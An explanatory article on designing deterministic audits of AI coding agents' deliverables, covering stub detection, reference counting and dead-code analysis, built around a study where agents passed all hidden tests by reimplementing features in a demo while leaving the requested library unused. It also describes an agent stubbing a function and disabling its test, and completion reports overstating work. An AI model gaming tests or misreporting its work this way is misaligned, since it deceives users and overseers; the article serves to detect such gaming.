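# Deterministic audits for incomplete work by AI coding agents: design and limits

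## What a deliverable audit asks, and the example used throughout

A deterministic audit of a coding agent's work is a program that applies fixed rules, not a language model's judgment, to check whether the files, functions and components the user requested exist, contain working code and are used elsewhere in the project. These audits are useful because coding agents sometimes stop early, leave placeholders or build something other than what the user asked for, and the tests usually used to score their work can miss these failures.

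A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a code project. The software, which engineers call a harness, carries out the model's requests and returns the results, so that the model can read files, edit them, run commands and try again. GitHub Copilot CLI, an agent that works from the command line, is typical: GitHub (2026) describes it as able to plan a complex task, edit files, run tests and "iterate until the job is done". Agents of this sort now write a good deal of the world's code. According to GitHub's own figures, which Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding* reported, more than 40% of the pull requests on its platform in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. (A pull request is a proposed change that other people can review before it joins the project.)

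When the agent stops, the user has new or changed files and a completion report, the closing message in which the agent states what it did. The report may not match the files. GitHub's Copilot documentation includes a sample complaint from a user whose agent had announced a "fully functional" application that the browser could not reach. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For a coding agent, the outcome that matters most is the deliverable, the code artifact the user asked for, such as a library. The deliverable does not include anything the agent builds to test or demonstrate that artifact.

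Benchmarks for coding agents mostly score the outcome with hidden tests. A test runs the delivered code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. It is hidden if the agent cannot read its source. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives the agent reported problems from popular Python projects and accepts a solution only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) notes that a benchmark usually ends when the hidden tests pass.

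### Repeatable and right

A check is deterministic if it always gives the same verdict on the same input. Coding agents are not deterministic, since the same prompt can produce quite different code on different days. Language models that act as judges are not deterministic either. Anthropic lists reproducibility as a strength of code-based graders and non-determinism as a weakness of model-based graders.

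A deterministic audit gives the same result every time, but that result can be wrong. If the rule is "the project contains a file called sort.ts", an empty file of that name will always pass. An audit can also fail correct work every time. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, another benchmark, that required the agent to write a script but didn't specify where to put it, while the tests checked only one location. An agent that chose a different folder would fail on every rerun, even though it had followed the instructions.

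*GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of 110 programming tasks in a networked game engine, checks separately whether its grading is repeatable and whether it is correct. It regraded all 1,210 submissions and got the same verdicts, which established that the grading was repeatable. To support the claim that the verdicts were also right, it tied 1,032 of the 1,114 tests to stated requirements, and an independent review then upheld the verdicts. Without such checks, a fixed test can stay wrong for years. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a 2026 audit in which OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one leading model did not solve consistently, and found material faults in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of them. Rerunning the tests would not have exposed any of these faults. The figure does not carry over to the whole benchmark, because the audit examined tasks where one would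 expect to find faults.

### Four questions about a deliverable

Suppose a user asks for a table library that includes a sort service, code that tracks which column the rows are sorted by and in which direction. Determining whether the agent delivered it involves four questions, and each needs its own kind of check.

A program can check whether the service exists by parsing the source code into a tree of classes, functions and statements, as a compiler does, and looking for a class with the right name. Parsing is more reliable than a plain text search, which would also find the name in a comment.

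The audit also checks whether the deliverable contains an implementation. A class may have the right name and methods while every method returns a fixed value or does nothing. Engineers call such code a stub. A program that parses the code can easily flag an empty method, or one that only raises a "not implemented" error, but a method full of plausible code that accomplishes nothing is much harder to detect.

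The auditor also checks whether anything uses the service. The basic method is reference counting (unrelated to the memory-management technique of the same name), which counts the places where other code imports or calls the service. A count of zero suggests dead code. A positive count doesn't prove that the program depends on the service, because code can call it and ignore the result. Ablation is a stronger check, in which the auditor replaces the service's code with code that does nothing and reruns the tests. If tests that passed before now fail, they depended on the service. If nothing changes, the tested behaviour doesn't depend on it, though untested behaviour might.

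Does it behave as the user asked? Answering this requires running the code and checking the results, which is what tests do. A sort service can exist, contain plenty of code and have a dozen callers, and still put 10 before 9 because it compares numbers as text. Parsing and reference counting are unlikely to catch that.

### Why a test suite samples behaviour

In software testing research, a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a partial function from sequences of test activity to true or false. Test activity means things done to a system and responses observed from it. "Partial" means that the function has no output for some sequences.

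They compare an oracle D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that covers every sequence and is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) implies D(a)). In general an oracle cannot be both, and in practice testers work with partial oracles, which can answer for only some inputs.

The survey introduces its notation with a system that squares its input, and the same example shows the consequence. If a test suite checks only the inputs 0 and 2, expecting 0 and 4, a function that doubles its input passes. Both expected results are right, but the suite doesn't test the input 3, where doubling gives 6 and squaring gives 9. The mistake is to conclude from two passing tests that the function is correct. More tests cover more inputs, but each new input usually needs its own expected result.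 *SpecGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark on whether agents can build reliable checks from written specifications, gives this as the reason a finite suite is bound to stay incomplete.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces one such gap through a real repair to Django, a web framework for Python. Django wraps the stream to which it prints messages. Calling "flush" on the wrapper should push out any waiting text at once, but it had no effect on the underlying stream. The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes again and then checks that the underlying stream received a flush at some point. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B added a flush to the *write* operation but did not fix the wrapper's own flush. The test passed because the writes before and after the flush call triggered the flush it checks for. When Gao cleared the record after a write and then called flush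 alone, nothing reached the stream. The patch also broke output objects that can write but have no flush, which had previously worked.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common this is across five benchmarks. For each solution that had passed its benchmark's tests, a language-model agent wrote further tests for requirements in the original prompt, keeping only those that the benchmark's reference solution passed. A second agent removed tests that demanded more than the prompt did. Of 4,487 passing solutions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. In one case, the official test had required only that a compressed snapshot be smaller than another, and the solution passed by cutting the compressed data short, which made it unreadable. The total depends on how a model interpreted each prompt's requirements, so a stricter or more lenient interpretation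 would change it. The individual failures are better supported, because anyone can rerun the test behind each one.

### The running example: a data table moved from React to Angular

In the Django and snapshot cases, one better test would have caught the defect. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a study from Microsoft, examines a request that is harder to cover with tests. Agents had to rebuild the table component from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, as a library, meaning a set of parts that other developers can combine in their own applications. The table lets people sort, select, resize and move around rows of data. Its original code is about 5,800 lines long and uses React, a common framework for web interfaces. The agents had to write their version in Angular, another such framework.

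The task file explicitly demanded "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out monolithic demos. It listed the components with their properties and style names, and a set of features with the form each should take in Angular (a service for sorting, for example), but left the inner workings to the agents. For everything else, the React code served as the specification. Where the written description was ambiguous, the React code's behavior counted as correct, and the agents were to reproduce even its bugs. Ma and colleagues chose this arrangement so that no one could blame a failure on vague instructions.

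Both agents were versions of GitHub Copilot CLI, one running Anthropic's claude-opus-4.7 and the other OpenAI's gpt-5.5, each with the settings and tools a paying user would get. Newer models have since superseded both. GitHub (2026) scheduled Claude Opus 4.7 for removal from Copilot on 2 October 2026, and Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot* reported the arrival of OpenAI's latest models in November. The study's findings about these two agents may therefore not hold for their successors. Each run started from a folder with four files and no project code, inside a container with unrestricted internet access. Copilot normally asks permission before it first uses a tool that can change files, but in these runs it approved every command automatically.

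Ma and colleagues scored the results with 222 hidden tests written in Playwright, a browser automation tool. Each test checks one visible behaviour against the React original. One clicks the same column heading twice and checks that the rows are in descending order; another hovers over a row and checks that a checkbox appears. The React table passes all 222 tests in the same set-up, so a faithful port can pass them too. The tests cover only part of what the original does, and the agents were told this in the task file.

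A library displays nothing until an application uses it, so the browser tests run against a demo, an application that lets people see and test the library's behaviour. Fluent UI's developers do the same with Storybook, a tool that displays components on separate pages called stories. The tests open each story by its identifier, click, type and drag, and check what the page does. They can run against any demo that has the expected identifiers.

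The experiment had three conditions, and only a file of working instructions differed between them:

- With no test access, the agent had to check its work against the React original by whatever means it chose, and to stop when it believed the work complete and correct.
- With in-loop tests and a cautionary prompt, the agent could run the 222 tests as often as it liked while it worked. It saw their names and whether each passed, never their source. The instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
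- With in-loop tests and a looser prompt, that caution was gone. The instructions told the agent to run the tests, fix the component behind each failure and run them again, and to finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

The looser prompt changed several passages, so a difference between the second and third conditions would not show which change caused it. Ma and colleagues' main comparison is between having the tests in the loop and not having them.

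Each agent worked through each condition three times, for a total of 18 runs, 12 of them with in-loop tests. The six runs without test access produced libraries but no demo that the tests could run on. For each of these, the researchers wrote a small host application that displays the library's components on the expected pages, then ran the same 222 tests. Hand-written hosts can distort a score. One early version supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked, and the researchers removed the extra code after comparing the host with the original.

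Next to the score they set an audit of the delivered source code, which sorts each part of the library it examines as in use, unused or missing. It covers four subsystems:

- selection, which records the rows the user has picked
- sorting, which records the column that orders the rows, and the direction
- column resizing, which records how wide each column is
- grid navigation, which records where the keyboard focus is as the user moves between cells with the arrow keys

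All four must keep state from one user action to the next, and the task required each as reusable code. Ma and colleagues left out purely visual matters such as cell sizes, which keep no state. They also left out virtualization (drawing only the rows currently on screen) because the React original leaves it to the application.

Every run therefore had the same requirement for a reusable library. The tests matched the behaviour of a working original, and no agent could read the tests' source. How could all 222 tests pass when the library is missing?

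## Turning the request into a checklist: files, functions and stubs

The hidden tests in the Microsoft study run against a demo, so an agent can pass them by writing the sorting and selection code directly into the demo, even if the library contains none. To detect this, an audit needs a separate list of what the library should contain. The list must follow from the request, and a program must be able to check each item without interpreting it.

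### From the task file to a list of rules

The task file that Ma and colleagues gave their agents is easy to convert into a checklist because its ten components and eight features are already in tables. Each component has a CSS class (a label that style sheets use to find elements on a page), and most have properties or events. For example, TableSelectionCell, the cell that holds a row's checkbox or radio button, has five properties, one event and the CSS class `fui-TableSelectionCell`.

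Some of these statements translate directly into rules, and others don't:

| Statement in the task file | Rule that a program can apply |
|---|---|
| TableSelectionCell has the properties `type`, `checked`, `indeterminate`, `subtle` and `invisible` | Find the component and compare the properties it declares with these five names |
| Its CSS class is `fui-TableSelectionCell` | Search the library's components for exactly this class |
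| Selection should be a service with a selection mode | Find a service that stores the selected rows, although the file gives no name to search for |
| Clicking an action button must not select the row | None, because someone has to run the component and click |

The file specifies the CSS class names but not the Angular ones. One agent called its resize handle `TableResizeHandleComponent`. A rule that required a class called exactly `TableResizeHandle` would have failed that agent for not using a name nobody had asked for.

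The services are harder to find because their names vary between runs. The class that handles selection is called `FuiTableSelectionService`, `TableSelectionService` or `TableFeatures`, and `TableFeatures` also handles sorting. Ma and colleagues also left the folder layout to the agents, so their audit program needs separate settings for some runs to record where the agent put its files. Naming the paths and classes in the request would avoid this work.

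For an ordinary project, the checklist might cover required paths, the names a package exports, function signatures (the parameters each function takes), a package manifest (the file that describes a package to packaging tools) and build commands. *dunnit*, an open-source checker whose version 0.3.0 dates from July 2026, keeps its list in a file called dod.yaml, after "definition of done". For a Python version of the table library, the file might look like this:

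```yaml
version: 1
base: origin/main
checks:
  - name: tests
    run: pytest -q
  - name: sort service exists
    run: python -c "from tables import SortService"
require:
  changed: [tables/**, tests/**]
  non_empty_diff: true
protected: [dod.yaml]
```

Every command under `checks` must finish with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success. *dunnit* runs the commands itself, regardless of what the agent reported. It has no setting for "this function must exist", but a command that imports the function can check for it.

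The other settings concern the diff, the line-by-line difference between two versions of a project. `base` sets the version to compare against. It defaults to the latest commit, which leaves out any work the agent has already committed. `non_empty_diff` fails an agent that changed nothing. `changed` requires at least one changed file in each listed folder. This is weak evidence, because adding a blank line to an old test is enough to pass.

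The `protected` setting lists files that the agent must not change. By default it includes dod.yaml, so an agent can't pass by deleting an item from its own checklist. A misspelt setting counts as an error, since a typo could otherwise switch off a protection without anyone noticing.

### Who writes the list, and what it may require

The person making the request should write the list, or at least approve it, before the agent starts. A list written afterwards is likely to describe whatever the agent produced.

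An agent can help draft the checklist, but its checks need review. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on code known to be correct. The code passed only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model. A list of names is much easier to write than a test suite, so the error rate should be lower, but a checklist could still reject correct code.

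The designer of an audit must decide whether to show the agent the checklist. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from giving an agent checks it could run. In this benchmark, agents build whole programs from deliberately vague descriptions and can ask a simulated user for details, including example inputs and outputs. Putting the same examples in the agent's folder as ready-to-run files raised GLM-5.1's pass rate on 50 tasks from 37.4% to 61.8%. The improvement extended to test cases the agent had never seen.

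The agent may do only enough to satisfy the list. If the list contains `SortService`, an empty class of that name will pass the import check, which is a reason to check the code inside the class too. Keeping the list secret would be a poor solution, because the agent would then have to guess the names.

The checklist may contain only what the request states, whoever writes it. Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark shows how easily a request and its checks can fail to match. It consists of 280 chains of 20 coding requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The projects' developers wrote the tests that serve as checks, and language models then wrote a request to match each set of tests. The models were told to name every module, class and function that the tests import, to give the signatures, and to add nothing that the tests don't cover.

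Three models from different companies then read each request beside its tests and judged whether it gave a competent engineer all the public behaviour needed to pass, without dictating the internal design. A request went into the benchmark only if all three accepted the same wording. Of 6,688 requests, 4,989 (74.6%) met this standard without rewriting. For the other 1,699, the reviewers reported 8,539 missing requirements, about five per request. Rewriting fixed most of these requests, and Cuadron and Gupta discarded 62 that the reviewers still disputed.

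After running agents on the benchmark, Cuadron and Gupta removed another 14 chains, from six projects, that the review had missed. In each, a hidden test depended on some detail of the developers' code that the requests had not mentioned, so a model failed the test when it built on its own earlier code but passed when it built on the developers' code. The reviewers were all language models, and Cuadron and Gupta have not yet reported a human review, so other mismatches may remain.

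The task file for the Microsoft runs asks for a "production-grade" library but doesn't mention a package manifest or unit tests. By the same standard, an audit can count them but shouldn't fail an agent for leaving them out.

### Presence checks, from the file to the build

Presence checks range from looking up a path, which takes milliseconds, to building the whole project. It makes sense to run the fast ones first, because there is no point in looking for a class in a file that doesn't exist.

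**The file exists.** *The Testability Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 59 popular Python projects that combine language models with modules named after mental faculties, such as a "theory-of-mind engine". The study extracted the paths of Python files from each project's top-level documentation and looked them up in the project's current list of files. In 25 projects (42%), at least one path had no matching file. Within those 25, the median share of missing paths was 8%, and the highest was 79.5%. In another 21 projects, every path was valid. The remaining 13 mentioned no code files.

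Chen and colleagues searched the projects' histories for all 186 missing paths and found that 159 of them (85.5%) had never existed in any visible commit. In these cases, the documentation described modules that nobody had added to the project, rather than describing files that had once existed.

The 42% does not estimate how often coding agents invent files, because the projects are an unusual group and the census did not establish whether people or agents wrote the documentation. The method would work equally well on a README that an agent delivers, provided someone reviews the errors. Chen and colleagues examined 206 extracted paths by hand and by rule and found that seven did not refer to the project's own code. Some were placeholders, such as `your_code.py`. Excluding such cases lowered one project's share of missing paths from 58.6% to 50%.

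**The file parses.** A file can exist but contain invalid code, for instance because the agent stopped halfway through a function. A parser will report the error and its line number. If parsing succeeds, the remaining source checks can use the syntax tree it produces.

**The symbol exists.** A symbol is a named piece of code, such as a class or function. *auditor*, an open-source program installed as auditr, can use a file's syntax tree to print the file's classes and functions. Comparing that output with the checklist reveals missing names. The tree also contains each function's parameters, so the same comparison can cover signatures.

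For a library, the check should include the package's exports, because other developers may be unable to import a class that exists only in an internal file. Reading the syntax tree is safe because it doesn't run any code, but it can miss names that a Python program creates while running. Importing the symbol catches those names, but it also runs any code that the file executes on import.

**The body is not empty.** An empty Python function may contain only the statement `pass`, an ellipsis or a docstring (a description in quotation marks). All three are easy to recognise in a syntax tree. Other unfinished functions contain real statements, and the audit needs the stub rules described below to find them.

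**The checksum matches the manifest.** A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one byte will almost certainly change the code. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, publishes a checksum for each file in a release. The checksum for the source archive of *dunnit* 0.3.0 begins with f086dadd. Anyone who downloads the archive can recompute the checksum and compare it with the published one.

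Checksums are useful in an audit when someone knows in advance what a file should contain, as with sample data that the agent had to leave alone or an archive that should be identical to the one the build produced. Cuadron and Gupta used them to make sure that all three reviewers had accepted the same text. Checksums can't be used to judge new code, because nobody knows the right bytes before the agent writes them. If the agent generates the checksum manifest after writing a stub, the stub will match it.

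**The project builds in a clean container.** A container is an isolated environment with its own files and installed software. While working in one, an agent may install packages, change settings and leave compiled files behind, so the project may build only there.

Peng and colleagues therefore run each finished project in a fresh container that starts from the same saved state as the agent's. Anything the agent installed by hand is lost, and network access is not guaranteed, so the delivered files must contain every installation step. The agents' instructions explain this and require a script at `rcb_tests/test.sh` that runs the test cases.

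Peng and colleagues tried six models, all since superseded, on 480 projects each. These are the numbers of projects with each kind of failure:

| Model | Required script missing | Build or runtime error | Wrong output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 | 25 | 387 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 25 | 443 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 170 | 291 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 40 | 387 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 127 | 304 |
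| MiniMax-M2.5 | 189 | 209 | 89 |

A project can appear in more than one column, so the numbers in a row don't add up to a total. Checking for a single file would have caught 189 of MiniMax's projects before anyone started a container, but none of GPT-5.5's projects, 443 of which produced wrong output. MiniMax's lower number in the last column doesn't indicate better code, because many of its projects never ran far enough to produce any output.

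Clean copies also help in checking changes to existing projects. In *SWE-Prometheus*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make projects easier to test, install and maintain. They applied each agent's change to a second clean copy, installed the project and ran its tests and quality tools. For comparison, they tried a fixed template that adds standard files without examining the project.

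In a project called Efficient-WAM, the template added an automated workflow that runs the tests and Ruff, a tool that finds errors and poor style in Python code. It also added one test, which always passes because its only check is `assert True`. In the same copy of the project, Ruff reported 117 errors, and the evaluation found no list of dependencies and no recognised way to install or build the project. The project would still have met a checklist that required only a test file and an automated workflow.

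Wu and colleagues scored six aspects of each project from 1 to 5, before and after the change. For each aspect they calculated the improvement as a share of the improvement possible:

(score after − score before) / (5 − score before)

They then averaged the results for each project. The template's mean score across ten projects was 0.272, higher than those of two of the ten AI models. Most of its gain came from tests, quality checks and documentation, where adding files can raise the score. It did not improve reproducible installation or dependency security in any project. Language models assigned these scores, so the scores are less repeatable than the results of the commands that exposed the problems in Efficient-WAM.

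### Finding stubs

A program can look for stubs by searching the text for tell-tale words or by examining the syntax tree. The following Python file contains three pieces of unfinished work and one deliberate placeholder:

```python
from abc import ABC, abstractmethod

class Sorter(ABC):
    @abstractmethod
    def compare(self, a, b):
        raise NotImplementedError

class TableSorter(Sorter):
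    def compare(self, a, b):
        # TODO: compare numbers as numbers
        return (str(a) > str(b)) - (str(a) < str(b))

    def sort(self, rows, column):
        raise NotImplementedError

    def direction(self):
        return "ascending"
```

The placeholder is `compare`, an abstract method in the class `Sorter`. Every usable subclass has to supply its own version, so the method in `Sorter` needs no working code and commonly just raises `NotImplementedError`.

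A text search for `NotImplementedError` and `TODO` flags the abstract method, the TODO comment and `sort`. The abstract method is a false positive. The comment marks a real defect, since this version of `compare` still treats numbers as text. `sort` is an ordinary stub.

A program can use a syntax tree to examine each function. It ignores any docstring, and if the remaining statements are only `pass`, an ellipsis or a raised `NotImplementedError`, it reports a stub unless the function is marked `@abstractmethod`. This rule flags `sort` and correctly skips the abstract method. It misses the TODO because Python's standard parser discards comments, so a thorough checker would also run a text search for comments.

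| Function | Text search | Syntax tree | Unfinished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Sorter.compare` | Flagged | Not flagged | No |
| `TableSorter.compare` | Flagged | Not flagged | Partly |
| `TableSorter.sort` | Flagged | Flagged | Yes |
| `TableSorter.direction` | Not flagged | Not flagged | Yes |

Neither method finds `direction`, which should return the current sort direction but always returns "ascending". A rule against functions that only return a constant would flag many correct ones. For example, a method that reports whether users can sort a column may rightly always return `False` if the column contains pictures. An agent could also evade the rule, even by accident, by storing the constant in a variable before returning it. The reliable way to find this defect is to reverse the sort order and check the direction again, because a test that checks only the initial direction would pass.

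The rules in *dunnit* apply to changed code, including new files the agent has not yet added to version control. They check for TODO and FIXME comments, `NotImplementedError` and its Rust equivalent, error handlers that discard the error, and comments that silence other checking tools. The documentation mentions no exception for abstract methods, and detection of hard-coded output is still on the roadmap. In the example above, *dunnit* would therefore probably flag the abstract method and miss `direction`.

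Given these error rates, it makes sense that *dunnit* only warns about stubs by default. If every match counted as a failure, a correct abstract class could stop a project from passing, and developers would have a good reason to turn the rule off. A team that finds the warnings accurate on its own code can use a strict setting to turn them into failures.

The tool's own demonstration shows how this default can let a stub through. An agent asked to repair a multiplication function replaces its body with a TODO and a raised `NotImplementedError`, and disables the test that would have exposed this. The contract's only command imports the module, which succeeds, and the two stub findings are warnings. The work fails only because separate rules detect the tampering with the test. If the agent had left the test file alone, this contract would have accepted the stub with two warnings. A contract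 that also ran the tests would have rejected it, because the function raises an error when the test multiplies 2 by 3.

*auditor* handles uncertainty differently, by classifying each of its 160 rules according to whether it produces "auto" findings, which the program determines automatically, or "candidate" findings, which are evidence for someone to judge. Only auto findings can fail a build. A call to `eval`, which executes text as code, is an auto finding if the text isn't fixed in advance. An error handler that silently discards the error is a candidate, because ignoring an error is sometimes the right choice.

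The classes describe how certain a finding is, and a separate rating gives its severity. A missing type annotation (a note saying what kind of value a function takes or returns) is an auto finding because the parser can determine whether the annotation is there, and its severity is low. None of the 160 rules checks for stubs or TODO comments, so on the sorting example the program would report missing annotations as auto findings but would not report that `sort` is unfinished.

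The documentation leaves the coding agent to judge candidates. That seems reasonable for style advice but would work poorly for stubs, because the agent would be deciding whether its own work was finished.

### Manifests and unit tests in the Microsoft runs

Ma and colleagues used simple presence checks to count some of the things a developer would expect in a well-made library, including Angular's packaging manifest, `ng-package.json`, and the unit-test files the agent had written (a unit test checks a small piece of code on its own). The counts excluded packages the agent had installed.

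The three Claude runs without test access each delivered a manifest and 10 or 11 unit-test files. The six Claude runs with in-loop tests delivered neither. The six GPT runs with in-loop tests also included no unit tests of their own, while every GPT run without test access included at least one unit-test file.

Ma and colleagues suggest that once the supplied tests defined what counted as finished, the agents treated everything else as optional. That fits the unit-test counts well, because an agent with 222 ready-made tests has less reason to write its own. The manifest counts are harder to interpret. All three Claude runs without test access used Angular's standard project generator, while five of the six with in-loop tests used only Vite, a general-purpose build tool. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may partly explain the missing manifests. Their results for strict type checking,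 a compiler setting that catches more errors, have a similar problem. All nine GPT runs had it switched on because the generator GPT chose enables it by default.

The counts are also a poor guide to whether the library worked. The three Claude runs that included unit tests still failed between 33 and 57 of the 222 hidden tests. A run without a manifest could still contain a library. In four of the six Claude runs with in-loop tests, the demo used the library's code for all four subsystems in the audit.

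## Is the delivered code used? Counting references

A presence check can show that a library contains a selection service, but the demo may not use it. To detect this, Ma and colleagues wrote a program that reads the delivered source code without running it. The program gives a verdict on each of the four subsystems in each of the 12 runs with in-loop tests, for a total of 48 verdicts.

### Three steps to a verdict

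The program first finds where the library defines a subsystem and classifies the code there. The subsystem counts as complete if it has a method that holds and changes its state, such as the set of selected rows or the width of each column. It counts as presentational if the library only draws something or passes on raw events, and as absent if the library has no code for it.

Presentational code can easily pass a presence check. In Claude's third run with the looser prompt (c9-R3 in the study), the library has a `TableResizeHandleComponent`, which draws the handle and reports how many pixels the user has dragged it. The library doesn't record column widths, because that calculation is in the demo. Developers who installed this library would get a resize handle but have to write the resizing themselves.

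The program then uses its folder settings to find the demo that the tests ran on.

Finally, the program counts the demo's runtime references to the subsystem, meaning the places where the demo imports or calls the library's code when it runs. Imports used only in type annotations don't count. The agents wrote in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with type annotations, and the compiler removes the annotations before a browser runs the code. In an example from TypeScript's *verbatimModuleSyntax*, a page of the language's documentation, a file imports `Car` only to state that a function takes a `Car`, and the compiler drops the whole import by default.

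In GPT's first run with the cautionary prompt (c3-R1), the library has a complete selection service, but the demo imports only types from the library and keeps its own set of selected rows. A text search for imports from the library would have counted these as use. Searching for the keyword `type` wouldn't identify all such imports, because the compiler also drops ordinary imports that the code uses only as types.

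Grid navigation needs a different rule because an Angular developer can attach behaviour to part of a page by writing a short label in the HTML template, without naming the class that contains it. In one Claude run, the navigation was built into a larger library component, so the demo got it by displaying that component. A search for class names would have missed this. The program therefore checks whether the demo drives grid navigation through anything that belongs to the library.

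The decision rule itself is short:

```
for each subsystem:
    state = classify(library, subsystem)
    if state is absent or presentational:
        verdict = missing
    else if runtime_references(demo, subsystem) > 0:
        verdict = in use
    else:
        verdict = unused
```

The program uses the reference count only if the library's version is complete. A demo that displays the resize handle from c9-R3 would therefore still get the verdict "missing" for resizing, no matter how many times it refers to the handle.

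Two verdicts from the study show the procedure at work:

| Step | GPT c3-R2, selection | Claude c9-R1, column resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Library code | `FuiTableSelectionService` | `ColumnSizingState` |
| Classification | Complete | Complete |
| Demo code | Has its own `selectedRows` and `toggleRow`, and never imports the service | Creates a `ColumnSizingState` and calls its `setColumnWidth` method |
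| Runtime references | 0 | More than 0 |
| Verdict | Unused | In use |

Both runs passed all 222 tests. In the GPT run, the agent wrote selection, sorting and resizing services for the library, then implemented all three features again inside the demo. The tests exercised only the demo's versions, and the agent wrote no unit tests, so the run gives no evidence that the library's services work.

### How reliable the 48 verdicts are

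The audit program uses only Python's standard library, which has no parser for TypeScript, so it looks for matching names instead of building a full syntax tree. Any match counts as a reference, whether or not the demo depends on the code. An accidental match can change a verdict from "unused" to "in use" but never the reverse, so Ma and colleagues conclude that the audit under-reports unused code.

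That conclusion holds for accidental matches but not for every error. If a setting pointed to the wrong demo folder, the count would be zero and a working service would appear unused. If the program overlooked the library's service, the verdict would be "missing". Both errors could happen because the researchers recorded some folder layouts by hand. A demo could also get its selection behaviour from a larger library component, as the Claude run did with navigation, but the special rule covers only navigation.

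The rule is also weaker than the definition of "in use", which requires the demo to call the library and not have its own version of the subsystem. The rule checks only for a call, so a demo that used the library's sorting on one page and its own sorting on ten others would pass.

The `--verify` option compares the program's results with the published table, and all 48 agree, so anyone can reproduce the table from the delivered code. The verdicts could still be wrong, because the same researchers produced both the program and the table, and a wrong folder setting could cause the same error in each. A stronger check would be to have people who had not seen the verdicts classify the 48 cases. Others could do this because the researchers have published the evidence behind every verdict, including file and line numbers for representative cases.

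The published table also covers the six runs without test access, which the program does not audit. The researchers inspected those by hand, and at least one verdict looks doubtful. The table lists grid navigation as in use for Claude's first run (c0-R1), but according to a note elsewhere in the study, that run's library has no directive for arrow-key movement. The host application, which the researchers wrote, supplied that behaviour. Under the decision rule, a library with no code for a subsystem should get "missing".

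Four of the 48 verdicts need a similar caution. GPT's third run with the cautionary prompt (c3-R3) delivered a library but no demo, so the researchers wrote a host for it too. The run's "in use" verdicts show that the researchers' host calls the library. They acknowledge that the agent never had to choose between calling the library and writing the behaviour into a demo.

### Looking for dead code without a checklist

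The Microsoft audit starts with a list of four subsystems and looks for uses of each. Dead-code finders need no such list because they search a project for anything it defines but never uses.

*auditor* has one rule of this kind, PY-DEAD-SYMBOL, which is very cautious. It reports a function, class or constant only if it is at the top level of a Python file and its name starts with an underscore, the convention for private code. The rule treats the name as used if it appears anywhere else in the project, even inside a string, or in a file's list of public names or the package's configuration. It exempts `__init__.py` files and special names that frameworks look for, such as `pytestmark`. Anything it reports is a low-severity candidate, which can't fail a build.

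It makes sense to leave out public names, because other projects may call a library's public function even if its own project never does. But most of what a user requests from a coding agent is public, so the rule would not report an unused `SortService`. It would also not report an unused method in any class, or an unused function called `_compare` if another file had a different `_compare` that was in use, or if only a test mentioned the name. A project with no findings could therefore still contain a lot of unused code.

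For a requested item, looking up the name directly is more useful. *auditor* has an optional project graph with a `usages` command, which lists how other code uses a given symbol. Running this command on each item in the request's checklist would show whether the demo uses it.

*Vulture*, another dead-code finder for Python, also reports public functions and methods. It records the names that the code defines and uses, then reports those that are defined but never used. Its documentation gives an example of a false alarm, in which a program stores the text "greet" in a variable, fetches the method of that name with Python's `getattr` function, and calls it. *Vulture* reports `greet` as unused because it doesn't connect the text with the method. *auditor* avoids this kind of error by counting names in strings, but this makes it miss dead code whose name appears in a string.

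*Vulture* gives each finding a confidence value, which is 60% for an unused function. Its documentation calls this value a very rough estimate. Developers can list false alarms in a whitelist file so that *Vulture* treats those names as used. In an audit of an agent's work, someone other than the agent should approve the whitelist, since adding a name to it is much easier than connecting a service to the application.

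The documentation also advises running *Vulture* again after deleting the code it found, because more dead code may appear. Suppose `sort_table` calls `compare_rows`, and nothing calls `sort_table`. Because `compare_rows` has a caller, Vulture doesn't report it until someone deletes `sort_table`. Similarly, an unused service could contain dozens of helper functions that all appear to be in use.

### Following calls from the start of the program

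Counting references misses a dead function if another dead function calls it. A call graph solves this problem. It has a node for each function and an edge from that function to every function it may call. The analysis starts at the program's entry points, such as its `main` function, and follows the edges. Any function it can't reach is dead.

*Finding unreachable functions with deadcode* (Donovan, 2023) describes a tool that finds functions a Go program can never call. Its example has two types, `Helloer` and `Goodbyer`, each with its own `Greet` method. The main function creates a `Helloer` and calls `Greet` through an interface, which can stand for any type that has the method. The program never creates a `Goodbyer`, so `Goodbyer.Greet` never runs, and neither does the function it calls, `goodbye`. Counting references would not reveal that `goodbye` is dead, because the call in `Goodbyer.Greet`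 counts as a reference.

The tool, *deadcode*, starts with `main` and records each reachable function's direct calls, its calls through interfaces, and the types it converts to an interface. A call through an interface can reach only the methods of types recorded so far. Each newly reached function may add more calls and types, so the tool repeats the process until it finds nothing new. No reachable code creates a `Goodbyer`, so the tool reports `Goodbyer.Greet` and `goodbye` as dead.

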